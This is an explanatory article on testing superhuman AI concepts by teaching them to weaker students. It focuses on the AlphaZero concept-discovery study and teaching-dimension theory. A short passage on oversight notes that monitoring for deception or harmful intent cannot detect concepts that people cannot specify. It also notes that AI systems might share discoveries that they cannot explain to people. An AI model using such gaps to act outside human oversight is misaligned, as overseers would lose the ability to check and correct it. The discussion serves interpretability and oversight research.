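# Using learnability by a weaker student as a test for superhuman AI concepts

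## What the test is and the ideas behind it

An AI system that outperforms every human expert may do so partly by using concepts that no human has. One proposed way to test for a suspected concept is to teach it to a weaker learner and measure whether the learner improves on cases it has never seen. The stronger system is the teacher, and the weaker learner is the student, which may be a smaller network, an earlier version of the teacher, or a person. A concept's teachability, or its learnability by a student, is how much a student that lacked the concept improves on unseen cases after being taught it.

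The problem behind the test is easiest to see in computer chess. As *The Industrialization of Research* (2026) points out, even the strongest grandmasters cannot always explain why an engine ranks one move above another, and people trust the move because the engine wins. Winning shows that the engine as a whole plays well, but it is poor evidence about any one pattern that a researcher finds inside it. A burst of internal activity that precedes the engine's oddest moves might carry chess knowledge that nobody has written down. It might also be noise that coincided with those moves by chance, or a flaw that the engine is strong enough to overcome.

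Examining the pattern more closely does not help much, because a network contains far too many candidates. *Xeno-Interpretability* (Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues, 2026) points out that if part of a network has N possible internal states, there are 2^N ways of dividing those states into two groups. Ten on–off units have 1,024 states, so the number of possible divisions has 309 digits. The paper argues that most of these divisions are arbitrary or reflect accidental correlations that the network never uses. Researchers also can't safely keep only the patterns that match familiar ideas, because the most valuable knowledge may be where human labels fit worst. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2025) examined a chess network of grandmaster strength. Its early layers encode human ideas such as control of the centre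 with up to 85 per cent accuracy, but accuracy is only 50 to 65 per cent in the deeper layers, which drive its better play.

Here, a concept is a unit of knowledge that sorts cases or guides choices and carries over to new cases. People need not have a word for it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the inner workings of neural networks, also treats human intelligibility as a property that some concepts have and others may lack. *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2025) adds that a concept must be useful, and explains usefulness through teaching. For example, someone who has grasped the concept of a beak can then pick out beaks on birds.

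### Concepts as directions in a network

The beak example also helps explain how a network could represent a concept. Suppose a neural network sorts photographs into birds and other animals. It passes each photograph through layers of simple units, each of which does a little arithmetic and outputs a number. These numbers are the network's activations for that photograph. Real layers have hundreds or thousands of units, but suppose one layer has just three, and that a photograph of a sparrow produces the activations (5, 1, 3) and a photograph of a cat produces (1, 4, 3). Subtracting the cat's activations from the sparrow's gives (4, −3, 0), or (0.8, −0.6, 0) when scaled to length one. The result is a direction, which describes how the activations change as the picture becomes more like the sparrow and less like the cat. Multiplying a photograph's activations by the direction, number by number,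 and adding the results gives a score, which is 3.4 for the sparrow and −1.6 for the cat.

A sparrow and a cat also differ in feathers, ears and probably background, so one photograph of each is not enough to tell what the direction represents. Researchers average over many photographs with beaks and many without before they subtract, then check the scores on new photographs. If animals with beaks score high and animals without them score low, whatever else is in the picture, the direction represents the concept of a beak. The highest-scoring photographs can serve as prototypes, the examples that show the concept most strongly.

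*A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) collects many concepts that lie along a straight line and several that do not, such as the days of the week, which some language models arrange in a circle. The survey also shows that results can depend heavily on how the researcher defines the categories. In one experiment it describes, Nanda and colleagues tried to read the state of the board from the activations of a network trained on records of the game Othello. Their accuracy was 62 to 75 per cent when they sorted the discs into black and white, but 99 per cent when they sorted them into "mine" and "yours", because the network organised the information by whose disc it was and not by colour.

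Engineers train a network by repeatedly adjusting its weights, the stored numbers that fix what arithmetic each unit does, and they save copies called checkpoints along the way. An early checkpoint of the bird network might tell birds from cats by the amount of sky in the picture because it hasn't yet learned to recognise beaks. Such a checkpoint is a convenient student because it has the same structure as the teacher but has learned less. The engineers can teach it by distillation, which means showing it photographs and adjusting its weights until its outputs match the teacher's, often including the teacher's degree of confidence ("bird, 97 per cent"). They keep some photographs, called held-out cases, out of this training and use them only to test the student, so that memorising the training photographs doesn't improve its score.

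### The four steps

With these pieces in hand, the test runs as follows.

1. Confirm that the student lacks the concept. The researchers give it cases that call for the concept and record how it does. If it already does well, later success is no evidence that the teaching worked.
2. Teach the concept, using prototypes together with the teacher's answers to them, an explanation in words, or both.
3. Examine the student on held-out cases that call for the same concept. For two networks a common measure is the agreement score, the share of test cases on which student and teacher make the same first choice.
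4. Give an equally ignorant second student the same amount of teaching about something else, and put it through the same examination.

The comparison student matters because almost any lesson from a much stronger teacher may improve a weak student somewhat. Suppose, with invented figures, that an early checkpoint gets 55 of 100 held-out photographs right, and 85 after beak lessons. An identical checkpoint gets 65 after lessons on randomly chosen photographs. Of the 30-point gain, 10 points come from having any lessons and 20 from the beak lessons in particular. The 20 points also depend on the choice of comparison. If the beak photographs happened to be sharper than the random ones, sharpness could explain part of the difference, and ruling that out would require a comparison set of equally sharp photographs.

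Schut and colleagues used a procedure of this type to filter candidate concepts from AlphaZero, a self-taught chess program, before trying the remaining ones with grandmasters. The idea that teaching is evidence of understanding is older. *On scientific understanding with artificial intelligence* (2022) proposed a test in which a human or a machine explains a scientific theory to a human student. The teacher counts as understanding the theory if a referee cannot distinguish the quality of the student's explanations from that of the teacher's. In *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, King (2026) cites an earlier version, Donald Michie's 1988 criterion that a machine's lesson should measurably improve human performance. King also gives a reason to grade performance rather than explanations: a language model can produce a persuasive account that has little to do with how it reached its conclusion.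 Such an account is less likely to inflate a student's score on new cases.

A student's failure to learn a concept is harder to interpret than success. The 2022 proposal assumes that a machine that truly understands something can always teach it, even when the subject is far beyond present experts. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) takes seriously the contrary possibility that machines use "alien concepts" that have no effective translation into human terms. If such concepts exist, a human student will fail to learn them even when they are good concepts.

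### Procedures that look similar

To test whether a network holds a familiar concept, researchers often train a probe, a small classifier that predicts human-supplied labels from the network's activations. The beak direction above is a simple probe. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* used probes to show that many human chess concepts are recoverable from AlphaZero, although the program had never seen a human game. But a probe needs labels, so it can look only for concepts that people already know how to label. Barez and colleagues also stress that a successful probe shows that information is present without showing that the network uses it. A student that learns from the teacher's answers never sees the activations, so whatever it learns must affect what the teacher does.

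Asking a person to predict a model's output comes closer to the student test. *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (Kim, Hewitt and colleagues, 2025) proposes measuring how well a person grasps a machine concept by their predictions on new examples, which is nearly the same as the third step of the student test. The paper defines a machine concept broadly, as any property determined by some function of the machine, from "the machine refuses to answer" to a superhuman chess strategy. In one illustration, a person talks with a model about what makes a response good, learns that it rates flowery language highly, and can then predict its judgements of new responses. That person has learned something about the model's preferences but may write no better than before. The student test, at its most demanding, requires the student to get better at the task itself.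 Kim and colleagues propose measuring improvement at the task, for example by a chess player's rating, when nobody can query the machine for the right answer.

The test uses distillation, but engineers mostly distil models to get a cheaper one, so they only need to know how well the small model performs. In experiments with simple linear models, *What Makes a Strong Model?* (2026) found that a student trained on 500,000 teacher-labelled examples came close to its teacher's error and did better than a model trained directly on 2,000 original examples. That result doesn't show whether the student learned the teacher's concepts or reached similar answers in another way, so the concepts have to be checked separately. *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations* (2026) does this for image classifiers. It fits probes to the smaller networks' activations,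 measures how well they recover 20 concepts drawn from the teacher, and reports the result alongside ordinary accuracy. The student test instead teaches the student a single concept and tests it on that concept.

The student test resembles training a strong model on a weak supervisor's labels mostly in vocabulary. In that training, the weak party stands in for a human and supplies the answers, and researchers hope the strong model will end up better than the labels it learned from. In the student test, the weak party is the one that learns. A weak model can also help a stronger one without any training. In *Allspark* (2026), a small language model writes passages into the reasoning of another, often stronger, model. On a problem about the area of an octagon, the second model answered 1053/2 on its own and reached the correct answer, 567, with the first model's passages. Its weights never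 changed, so it would be no better at solving the next octagon problem on its own. Held-out cases distinguish learning from this kind of help because the student must handle them without the teacher.

### What a pass could support

If a student passes, the narrowest conclusion is that it learned something, meaning it does better on new cases than it did before and better than a student that had other lessons. The scores support this directly if there are enough test cases to rule out luck, but most people who run the test will want to conclude more.

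A further claim is that the concept is real, which here means that it describes the world and not only the teacher. Beaks are real because a zoologist who has never heard of the network can check for them. A model's preference for flowery language, taken as a concept of good writing, may not be real, however reliably people learn to predict it. The practical check is whether applying the concept improves results by some standard that does not come from the teacher, such as games won or experiments that turn out as predicted. Finding a genuine structure inside the network is not enough. Pierucci and colleagues look for internal patterns that recur across contexts and that change the model's behaviour when researchers interfere with them, but a consistent mistake could meet both conditions. A student could also learn that mistake, and the agreement score would then count the student's errors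 as successes because it marks them against the teacher's answers.

A different claim is that people can oversee the concept's use, meaning that they can tell when the system is acting on it, judge whether the resulting behaviour is acceptable, and correct it when it is not. People may be unable to do this even if the concept is real. *Can AI Follow In Einstein's Footsteps?* (2026) raises the possibility that AI systems will make discoveries they can communicate to one another but cannot explain to people. A network student could then pass the test where every human student failed. Even a human student who passes may not recognise when the system is using the concept. For example, a player who has learned to find a strange winning move in a set of puzzles may be unable to tell, in a live game, whether the engine chose its move for the same reason. Correction is a separate difficulty, since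 Barez and colleagues warn that even a verified account of a mechanism inside a network does not automatically give reliable control over the behaviour it produces. Pierucci and colleagues also observe that current monitoring works with categories that people can specify, such as deception or harmful intent. Monitoring of that kind cannot look for a concept that people can apply but cannot specify.

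## The AlphaZero study: filtering chess concepts by teaching them

Schut and colleagues looked for chess ideas in AlphaZero without guessing in advance what they would be. They generated many candidate directions inside its network and discarded those that did not help a weaker network. They then dropped those that already seemed to appear in human games, and showed examples of some of the rest to four of the world's best players. The work appeared as a preprint, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023), and then in *PNAS* in 2025. The study applies the student test to both networks and people, but the network test is much stronger because it has a control.

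### From rejected lines to a direction

AlphaZero combines a neural network with a search. Given a position, the network outputs a policy, which is a probability for each legal move, and a value, which is a prediction of the game's result. The search then tries out continuations, using these outputs to choose which ones to extend, and records each branch's visit count and estimated value. AlphaZero plays the move the search selects. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* notes that this may not be the move the policy rates highest.

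Each search therefore leaves behind one line of play that AlphaZero prefers and many that it considered and rejected. If AlphaZero had a reason for its plan, Schut and colleagues supposed, something in the network's activations should be stronger along the preferred line than along the rejected ones. To find it, they looked for a direction v that solves this problem:

minimise ‖v‖₁ subject to v · z⁺(t) ≥ v · z⁻(t, j), for every t ≤ T and every j ≤ T̃

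Here z⁺(t) is the list of activations t moves into the preferred line, and z⁻(t, j) is the list at the same depth in a rejected line that branches off at step j. T is the length of the line, and T̃ is usually T − 5, so that even the last rejected line continues for several moves after it branches off. The dot stands for the multiply-and-add score from the beak example. ‖v‖₁ is the sum of the sizes of v's entries, ignoring their signs. Making it small tends to push most entries to exactly zero, and a vector with mostly zero entries is called sparse. The researchers use sparsity to implement the "unit" in "unit of knowledge", since a sparse direction leaves out unnecessary activations.

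Suppose a layer has three units. In one comparison, the first unit's activation is 2 higher along the preferred line than along the rejected one, the second's is 1 higher, and the third's is the same. In another, the first is again 2 higher, but the second is 1 lower and the third is still the same. Only the first unit is consistently higher along the preferred line. If the weighted sum of activations must be at least 1 higher along the preferred line in each comparison, the smallest weight vector that works is (0.5, 0, 0).

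The printed problem does not include the margin of 1 used here. Without it, the zero vector satisfies every inequality and has the smallest possible sum, so any working version needs a margin or another rule that excludes the zero vector.

AlphaZero sometimes chooses a plan because of what it prevents, such as the loss of a piece. For those cases the researchers reversed the inequality, so that the concept is weaker along the preferred line. They also ignored pairs of lines that the search rated about equally, because the choice between them may have been arbitrary. They concentrated on positions where AlphaZero disagreed with a version of itself 75 points lower on the Elo rating scale, a gap at which the stronger version should score about 61 per cent against the weaker one. A concept that explains such disagreements probably emerged late in training and is unlikely to be elementary.

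Finding a vector that satisfies the inequalities is still weak evidence of a concept. One of the layers Schut and colleagues searched has 16,384 units, while a line 20 moves deep with 15 branching points yields at most 300 inequalities. With so many more numbers to choose than conditions to meet, some vector will usually fit, whether or not AlphaZero's choice of moves reflects an idea that applies to other positions. They acknowledge that many of their vectors represented familiar ideas or applied to a single position.

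Later work on a similar network also suggests that preferred and rejected lines are hard to tell apart in general. *Contrastive Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Planning of Chess-Playing Agents* (Poupart, 2024) extended the approach to Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program modelled on AlphaZero. Poupart trained a second network to rewrite Leela's activations as combinations of a limited number of features, then trained a probe to tell from those features whether a position came from a preferred or a rejected line. On unseen examples, the probe's F1 score, which combines false alarms and misses, was 0.578, while guessing on an even mixture would give about 0.5. The probe had to work for every kind of plan at once, a harder task than Schut and colleagues gave any single vector. Poupart then interpreted features by looking at the boards that activated them most, and found some that seemed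 to concern the king's protection or threats by a rook. Nobody tested whether a human or machine player could use these features.

### Choosing the lessons and the student

To turn a vector into lessons, Schut and colleagues looked for prototypes by running AlphaZero's search on other positions and keeping those where the same vector scored the preferred line at least as high as a rejected line at every depth. In one prototype, White's queen and rooks are aimed at a weakened black king, and most strong players would continue the attack by capturing a pawn with a rook. AlphaZero instead withdraws the queen to regroup on the other side of the board, and this slow plan is the only one that keeps White's advantage. The researchers describe the concept roughly as manoeuvring pieces across the whole board.

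Some positions will meet the conditions by accident. Ten independent comparisons would all hold by chance once in 1,024 tries, and the true rate is probably higher because successive positions in a line resemble one another. The teaching stage can catch a vector whose prototypes are mostly accidents, because a student that studied half of those prototypes would gain little when tested on the other half.

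The student had to lack the concept but play chess well enough to learn it. To choose one, Schut and colleagues measured each AlphaZero checkpoint's agreement score with the finished network on the concept's prototypes, and took the latest checkpoint that scored below 0.2. The scores compared the two policies alone, without search.

In the displayed results, the student is the checkpoint from 16,000 training iterations, which is very weak by AlphaZero's standards. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* reports that a checkpoint of the same age lost all 100 of its games against the checkpoint from 32,000 steps. The former world champion Vladimir Kramnik judged that it had only a crude grasp of what the pieces are worth. Such a student can miss a subtle regrouping of the queen simply because it counts pieces badly. A low agreement score therefore shows that the student doesn't find the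 right moves, but not that it misses them because it lacks the concept.

### Teaching with the whole policy

The researchers split each concept's prototypes at random into a teaching group and a held-out group. During teaching, they adjusted the student's weights to reduce the KL divergence between the two policies. KL divergence (short for Kullback–Leibler) measures how badly one set of probabilities stands in for another:

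KL(teacher, student) = Σ p(a) · log [p(a) / q(a)]

The sum is over the possible moves a, where p(a) is the teacher's probability for move a and q(a) is the student's. It is zero when the two policies match and grows when the student gives little probability to moves the teacher favours.

Suppose a position offers three moves, to which the teacher gives probabilities of 0.70, 0.20 and 0.10 and the student 0.20, 0.50 and 0.30. The KL divergence, using natural logarithms, is 0.58. If lessons move the student's probabilities to 0.40, 0.45 and 0.15, the divergence falls by two-thirds, to 0.19. The student still prefers the second move, however, so its agreement score on the position is still zero. Teaching by KL divergence thus rewards partial progress, while the agreement score counts only first choices. The full policy also shows the student how AlphaZero rates every alternative, and between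 two networks from the same training run it might carry hidden signals unrelated to the concept.

On held-out prototypes, the students' agreement with AlphaZero rose quickly. After 50 epochs (passes through a small set of teaching prototypes), a student matched the level that AlphaZero itself had needed between 10,000 and 250,000 iterations of self-play to reach on the held-out positions. In the preprint version of the paper, Schut and colleagues give the upper end of that range as 100,000 instead of 250,000, and their appendix lists five epochs where the main text has 50.

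The comparison with a much later checkpoint covers only the positions that belong to one concept, so fifty epochs did not make the student as strong as that checkpoint overall. The saving is also less surprising because the student was given the good moves, while AlphaZero had to discover them by playing itself. Still, the speed shows that the prototypes share something a network can learn from a few examples and apply to others.

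Schut and colleagues report that this stage removed 97.6 per cent of the candidate concepts. They give the figure in the same sentence as the rule for choosing a student, so it isn't clear how many candidates failed because students could not learn them and how many because no suitable student could be found. Only the first kind of failure means that a vector is probably noise, because a vector without a suitable student was not really tested.

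Such heavy selection also inflates some scores slightly. When researchers keep only the best few per cent of a large pool of concepts, some survive because their held-out positions happened to suit them. Testing the survivors on a third group of prototypes, used for neither teaching nor selection, would give a fairer estimate.

### How much of the learning was about the concept

For comparison, Schut and colleagues taught other students with positions sampled at random from AlphaZero's games, again with AlphaZero's policy as the answer, and tested both groups of students on both kinds of position. They used AlphaZero's games rather than human ones so that the control examples would be high quality and close to what the student had seen in training. In the preprint, they say they picked the control positions with a random vector in place of the concept's vector.

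The students that studied a concept did much better on its held-out prototypes than the students that studied random positions, which rules out the idea that any lesson from AlphaZero would have done as well. But the concept-taught students also improved more on random positions, so studying one supposed concept prepared them better for chess in general than studying random positions did.

That makes it harder to claim simply that the student learned the specific concept. Some of its advantage on the concept's own prototypes must come from whatever made training on prototypes better overall. Prototypes are positions where one plan is clearly better than another, so a student may learn more from each one than from a typical position in a game. A weak student may also have learned some basic chess from them, such as what a piece is worth, which would help it in all positions.

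Subtraction can separate the two effects. Suppose, with invented figures, that concept lessons raise agreement by 30 points on the concept's prototypes and 15 on random positions, while random lessons raise it by 12 and 8. The concept lessons then have an advantage of 18 points on the prototypes and 7 on random positions. Only the 11-point difference between those advantages is evidence that the student learned this concept in particular.

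The preprint offers some support for a remainder of this kind, because concept-taught students gained less on random positions than on the concept's own positions. But that comparison is biased in the concept's favour. The researchers chose each student because it scored below 0.2 on the concept's prototypes, so it had much room to improve there and possibly less on random positions. A more demanding control would teach a student one concept and test it on the prototypes of another. If lessons on concept A helped with concept B as much as lessons on B did, the vectors would have identified good teaching material but not separate concepts.

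Control positions can also be made to resemble the prototypes closely. Press and Golubev (2026) did this in *Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs*, which studies how well language models explain moves chosen by the chess engine Stockfish. Each explanation is a yes-or-no rule about the board, such as "Black has a pawn on d6". The rule should be true of positions after the engine's best move and false of positions after a weaker one. Press and Golubev added "nearby negatives", which follow the good line for a while and then include one weak move that loses the advantage. These boards look much like the good ones, so a rule that relies on an incidental feature will wrongly be true of them too. In their example, the pawn on d6 separates the good positions from the ordinary bad ones, but it also appears in a nearby negative.

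A rule's score in that study is its lowest accuracy across the three groups of unseen positions. Eight language models averaged 0.079 out of 1 when they proposed rules for each move, and 0.235 when they chose from rules they had first tested on 200,000 other positions. These scores are for written rules, not students' play, but they show how much a test can miss if its wrong cases are easy to tell from its right ones. Students in the AlphaZero study faced no such near misses, so a student might have learned to withdraw the queen whenever the board looked roughly like the prototypes, including in positions where the attack would have won.

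### Filtering for novelty

A concept that passes the teaching stage may be something every club player knows. Schut and colleagues tried to remove such concepts by comparing positions from AlphaZero's games with positions from grandmasters' games. They passed 17,184 positions of each kind through AlphaZero's network and recorded the activations. The rank of a set of activations is the number of independent directions needed to reproduce all of them. In layer 19, at the end of the network's main trunk, the rank was 8,269 for AlphaZero's games and 7,857 for human games. In layer 23, which feeds the policy, it was 6,771 for AlphaZero's games and 6,544 for human games. The ranks of the raw board descriptions were nearly equal (728 and 730), so the gap was not simply due to more varied positions in AlphaZero's games. The researchers looked for concept vectors in layers 19 and 23 because AlphaZero's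 games had the higher rank there.

The novelty score applies the same comparison to a single vector. From each collection of games the researchers extracted a set of perpendicular directions, here written u, and asked how well the first k of them could rebuild the concept vector v:

novelty = min ‖v − Σ βᵢ uᵢ(human)‖² − min ‖v − Σ γᵢ uᵢ(AlphaZero)‖²

The coefficients β and γ are the numbers that make each leftover as small as possible. For example, take v = (0.6, 0.8), and suppose the direction from human games is (1, 0) and the direction from AlphaZero's games is (0, 1). Fitting v with the human direction leaves 0.8² = 0.64, and fitting it with AlphaZero's leaves 0.6² = 0.36. The novelty score is the first leftover minus the second, or 0.28. A positive score means that AlphaZero's games describe the concept better. Schut and colleagues kept a concept only if its score was positive for every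 k they tried. This removed 27.1 per cent of the concepts that had survived teaching, so between 17 and 18 of an original 1,000 would remain.

This is a reasonable way to avoid arguing over whether an idea is "really" new, but it measures something narrower than human ignorance. It compares two sets of games as AlphaZero's network represents them, so an idea that grandmasters understand but seldom get to play, perhaps because good opponents prevent it, would count as novel. The researchers accept that a new concept may be closely related to old ones, and that any description of it will sound familiar because it uses familiar words.

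### The grandmaster trial

For the final stage, Schut and colleagues recruited four players ranked in the top 0.004 per cent worldwide, all of whom hold or have held world championship titles. Lichess' blog post about the study, *Concepts Discovered by AlphaZero*, names them as Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. The published scores are anonymous. Kramnik had earlier co-written *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, so at least one participant was already familiar with AlphaZero's style.

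The trial had three phases. The players first tried to solve four puzzles for each concept, choosing a move and explaining their thinking. They then studied the same puzzles with the lines that AlphaZero's search preferred. Finally, they solved new puzzles for the same concepts. The researchers randomly assigned puzzles to the first and third phases. Schut and colleagues report in the preprint that the phases lasted two hours, one hour and two hours. Nobody told the players which puzzles shared a concept or what the concepts were, so they could learn only from AlphaZero's moves.

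| Grandmaster | Solved before teaching | Solved after teaching | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +42 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 | +25 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +17 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 | +9 |
| All | 13 of 52 | 24 of 51 | +22 |

All four improved. (The paper gives the fourth player's gain as 6 per cent, which would be correct for 7 out of 16.) The players covered 13 concepts between them, and their scores rose on 8, stayed the same on 3 and fell on 2. No concept was tried on more than one player, so a failure could be due to the concept, the player or the particular four puzzles.

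Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12, and call the gain statistically significant. The standard error estimates how much an average might vary by chance. Here it should be the standard deviation of the 13 changes divided by the square root of 13. The average is correct, since 11 extra puzzles over 13 concepts is 0.85, but the standard error does not fit the other published counts.

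Every change is a whole number of puzzles, and the changes must add up to 11, with eight gains, three zeros and two losses. The least scattered list that fits has five gains of two, three gains of one, three zeros and two losses of one. Its standard deviation is 1.14 and its standard error is 0.32. Any other list that fits has a larger standard error. A standard error of 0.12 would require almost every change to be zero or one, and even one loss makes it impossible.

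The average gain would be seven standard errors above zero if the standard error were 0.12, which would rule out luck, but it is only 2.7 above zero if the standard error is 0.32. If teaching had no effect, a result at least that far from zero would occur about 2 per cent of the time, which still passes the usual 5 per cent threshold. But 0.32 is the most favourable case. If one of the losses was of two puzzles and one of the gains was of three, the result would fall just short of the threshold. A cruder test ignores the size of the changes and counts only their direction. Eight or more of ten would go the same way by chance 11 per cent of the time. These calculations also treat the 13 concepts as independent, although they come from only four people. The scores are evidence of improvement rather than of no effect, but much weaker evidence than the published standard error suggests.

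### What the improvement might be

Even if the improvement is real, it may not come from concept learning, and Schut and colleagues list several alternatives. The later puzzles may have been easier, a serious possibility with four puzzles per concept in each phase. Some players may have overthought their answers. The middle phase may also have primed players to look for complicated and counterintuitive moves in general, without teaching them the chosen concepts. The researchers reply that players at this level look for such moves anyway and should be harder to prime than amateurs. They acknowledge that they cannot tell how large the effect was and that statistical conclusions would require a larger study. In a summary on their Oxford research group's website, they call the human study preliminary and its result a proof of concept.

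A control group would have addressed most of this. The network students had one, but no grandmaster spent the middle phase studying AlphaZero's lines from random positions. Such a player would also have learned that AlphaZero tends to play quiet moves and long-term sacrifices, and would also have had two hours to warm up. If players with random lessons had improved by a similar amount, the gains would not have depended on the particular concepts taught. This comparison matters because the concept lessons also improved the networks' play on unrelated positions. World champions are scarce, but a trial could give each player real lessons for some concepts and random lessons for others.

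One of the published puzzles shows how hard it is to tell what a grandmaster was missing. The player developed a bishop to e3, a natural move that follows the usual principles. AlphaZero first moves the bishop to g5, provoking Black to attack it with a pawn, and then retreats to e3. The only difference is that Black's pawn is now on h6 instead of h7. Several moves later, that lets White give up the queen for a bishop and a knight and come out better, whereas the same sacrifice loses with the pawn on h7. The player solved none of the four puzzles on this concept at first, and later solved two of four.

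Lichess doubts that a missing concept was the problem. Provoking a weakness is a standard idea, and a grandmaster may well notice the chance to do it but reject it because the queen sacrifice is too many moves deep to see. On this account, AlphaZero is better at working out when a familiar idea succeeds. Schut and colleagues agree that the individual ideas are known, but they think the way AlphaZero combines them is new. They also concede that it is not obvious what this puzzle shares with another prototype of the same concept, in which White prepares an unusual pawn sacrifice. They mapped the concept's connections to familiar ones and found links to gaining space and recapturing pieces, but these links don't define the concept.

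The objection about calculation is weaker for the network students. Both policies chose moves without search, so a student could not improve by looking further ahead, as a person can. It had to get better at recognising what to do from the position itself. For the grandmasters, the trial cannot distinguish a new concept from a better sense of when long calculation is worthwhile.

### Agreement is not strength

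In both halves of the study, the student succeeds by choosing AlphaZero's move. AlphaZero is far stronger than any of its students, so copying it will usually improve their play. But the measure depends on which moves this particular AlphaZero chooses, and separately trained versions do not always choose the same ones.

*Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* gives an example from the Ruy Lopez, an opening in which many experts consider Black's two main replies at the third move equally good. The researchers trained AlphaZero four times from different random starting points. Two of the networks gave one reply a probability of about 90 per cent, and the other two gave the other reply between 85 and 90 per cent. A student that learned from one of the first pair would score zero on this position if graded against one of the second pair, although its move and understanding would be no worse.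 Similarly, a grandmaster who found a different but equally strong plan would have failed the puzzle.

Schut and colleagues measured how often their students chose AlphaZero's move rather than how many games they won, so copied mistakes also counted as successes. Scoring moves by their results avoids both problems. Press and Golubev, for instance, class a position as good if Stockfish's evaluation shows that the advantage survives, so several continuations can qualify. Schut and colleagues could have used an independent engine to measure how much each grandmaster's move gained or lost, before and after the lessons, or had taught and untaught checkpoints play each other.

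## How many examples a concept takes to teach

The students in the AlphaZero study improved on held-out positions after studying only a small set of prototypes. Learning from so few examples suggests a real pattern, because nobody can work out the rest of a list of unrelated answers from a few entries. Computer scientists have formalized this argument by counting the examples a teacher needs. Their results support part of the argument, but also show that the count depends on the student as well as the concept.

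### Teaching sets and the teaching dimension

*Teachability in Computational Learning* (Shinohara and Miyano, 1990) and *On the Complexity of Teaching* (Goldman and Kearns, 1992) independently introduced the same basic measure. In both, a concept is a rule that labels every possible case positive or negative. The concept class, C, is the set of concepts the student considers possible before teaching starts. The teacher knows which one is the target and shows the student some cases with their correct labels. A teaching set for the target is a set of labelled cases that fits the target and no other concept in C.

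The teaching dimension of the class is the size of the smallest teaching set for its hardest concept:

TD(C) = max over concepts c in C of [ min |T| over teaching sets T for c ]

Here |T| is the number of examples in T. The minimum means that the teacher picks the best possible examples for each concept, and the maximum selects the concept that still needs the most examples. The student only has to be consistent, meaning that it never settles on a concept that contradicts the examples. Any consistent student must end up with the target because the examples rule out every other concept in the class. Goldman and Kearns set this requirement to exclude prearranged codes, in which the choice of examples reveals the target regardless of their labels.

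### Three classes

Suppose a machine has a dial with 1,000 marks and may overheat from some mark upward. This class has 1,001 concepts, one for each mark where overheating could begin and one for a machine that never overheats. If overheating begins at 600, the teacher shows that 599 is safe and 600 is not, and no other concept fits both examples. The concepts at the two ends need only one example each. If mark 1,000 is safe, for instance, the machine never overheats. The teaching dimension is therefore 2, and it would still be 2 with a million marks.

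*Machine Teaching for Bayesian Learners in the Exponential Family* (Zhu, 2013) uses a continuous version of this problem to show how much a teacher can reduce the number of examples a student needs. After n random examples, the student's estimate of the threshold is typically off by about 1/n of the line. A student that chooses its own questions can halve the uncertainty each time, so its error shrinks like 1/2ⁿ. A teacher needs only two examples and can place them as close to the threshold as they like. On the 1,000-mark dial, a student that asks its own questions needs up to ten, and one that sees marks at random needs 1,500 draws on average to see both 599 and 600.

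The dial's finite number of marks matters here. Moran, Shpilka and colleagues (2015) point out in *Teaching and compressing for low VC-dimension* that if the cases are all the rational numbers, no finite set of examples teaches a threshold exactly, because other thresholds always fit between the closest examples on either side of it.

The second class describes a machine with n parts, at most one of which is faulty. It consists of all single points plus the empty set. If a part is faulty, the teacher only has to show that part. If nothing is faulty, each example of a working part rules out only that part as the faulty one, so the teacher has to show all n. With 100 parts, 100 of the concepts need one example each, and the concept with no faulty part needs 100. Goldman and Kearns prove that no concept in a class of 101 can need more than 100 examples, since a teacher never needs more than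 one example to rule out each other concept.

The third class contains every possible labelling of n points, so it has 2ⁿ concepts. Every concept in the class needs n examples, because if the teacher leaves out just one point, two labellings still fit, differing only at that point. However many examples the student has seen, exactly half of the remaining labellings mark any unseen point as positive, so a student with no preference among them can only guess on held-out cases.

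### Random examples and the VC dimension

A teacher picks examples, but much of learning theory assumes they arrive at random. The standard measure for that setting is the VC dimension, named after Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis. It is the size of the largest set of points that a class of concepts shatters, meaning that the concepts produce every possible pattern of labels on those points.

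The dial has a VC dimension of 1. Any single mark can be safe or unsafe, but no threshold makes a lower mark unsafe and a higher one safe, so no pair of marks can take all four patterns of safe and unsafe labels. The machine with at most one faulty part also has a VC dimension of 1, because two parts are never both faulty. The class of all labellings of n points has a VC dimension of n, because it includes every possible pattern.

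The VC dimension, here d, limits how many random examples a student needs to be approximately right. In the form that Moran and colleagues give, the theorem covers any number of examples m for which

2(2m + 1)ᵈ (1 − ε/4)ᵐ < δ

If m is large enough, then with probability at least 1 − δ, every concept in the class that fits m random examples is wrong on at most a fraction ε of cases from the same source. For d = 1 and ε = δ = 0.05, the formula gives m = 889, however many parts the machine has. If the machine has a million parts and none is faulty, a teacher must show all million to prove it, but after 889 random examples every consistent student will very probably be right on at least 95 per cent of cases. Shinohara and Miyano built a similar class and remarked that natural examples were more useful there than any moderately sized set a teacher could select.

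The teacher's task is longer because the teacher must rule out every rival concept, including those almost identical to the target. Any two concepts about the faulty machine disagree on at most two parts. If the machine has 100 parts, a student that picks one of these concepts at random labels at least 98 of them correctly. It would also score about 98 per cent on randomly chosen held-out cases without having learned anything, so the student test uses only cases that require the concept.

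The VC dimension can also be larger than the number of examples needed to teach a concept. Goldman and Kearns construct a class that, at one size, has 1,024 concepts. Each concept has one case that is positive for it and for no other concept, and ten further cases whose labels spell out the concept's number in binary. One example is enough to teach any of these concepts, but the VC dimension is 10 because the labels of the ten binary cases take every possible pattern across the class.

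### Teaching the easiest concepts first

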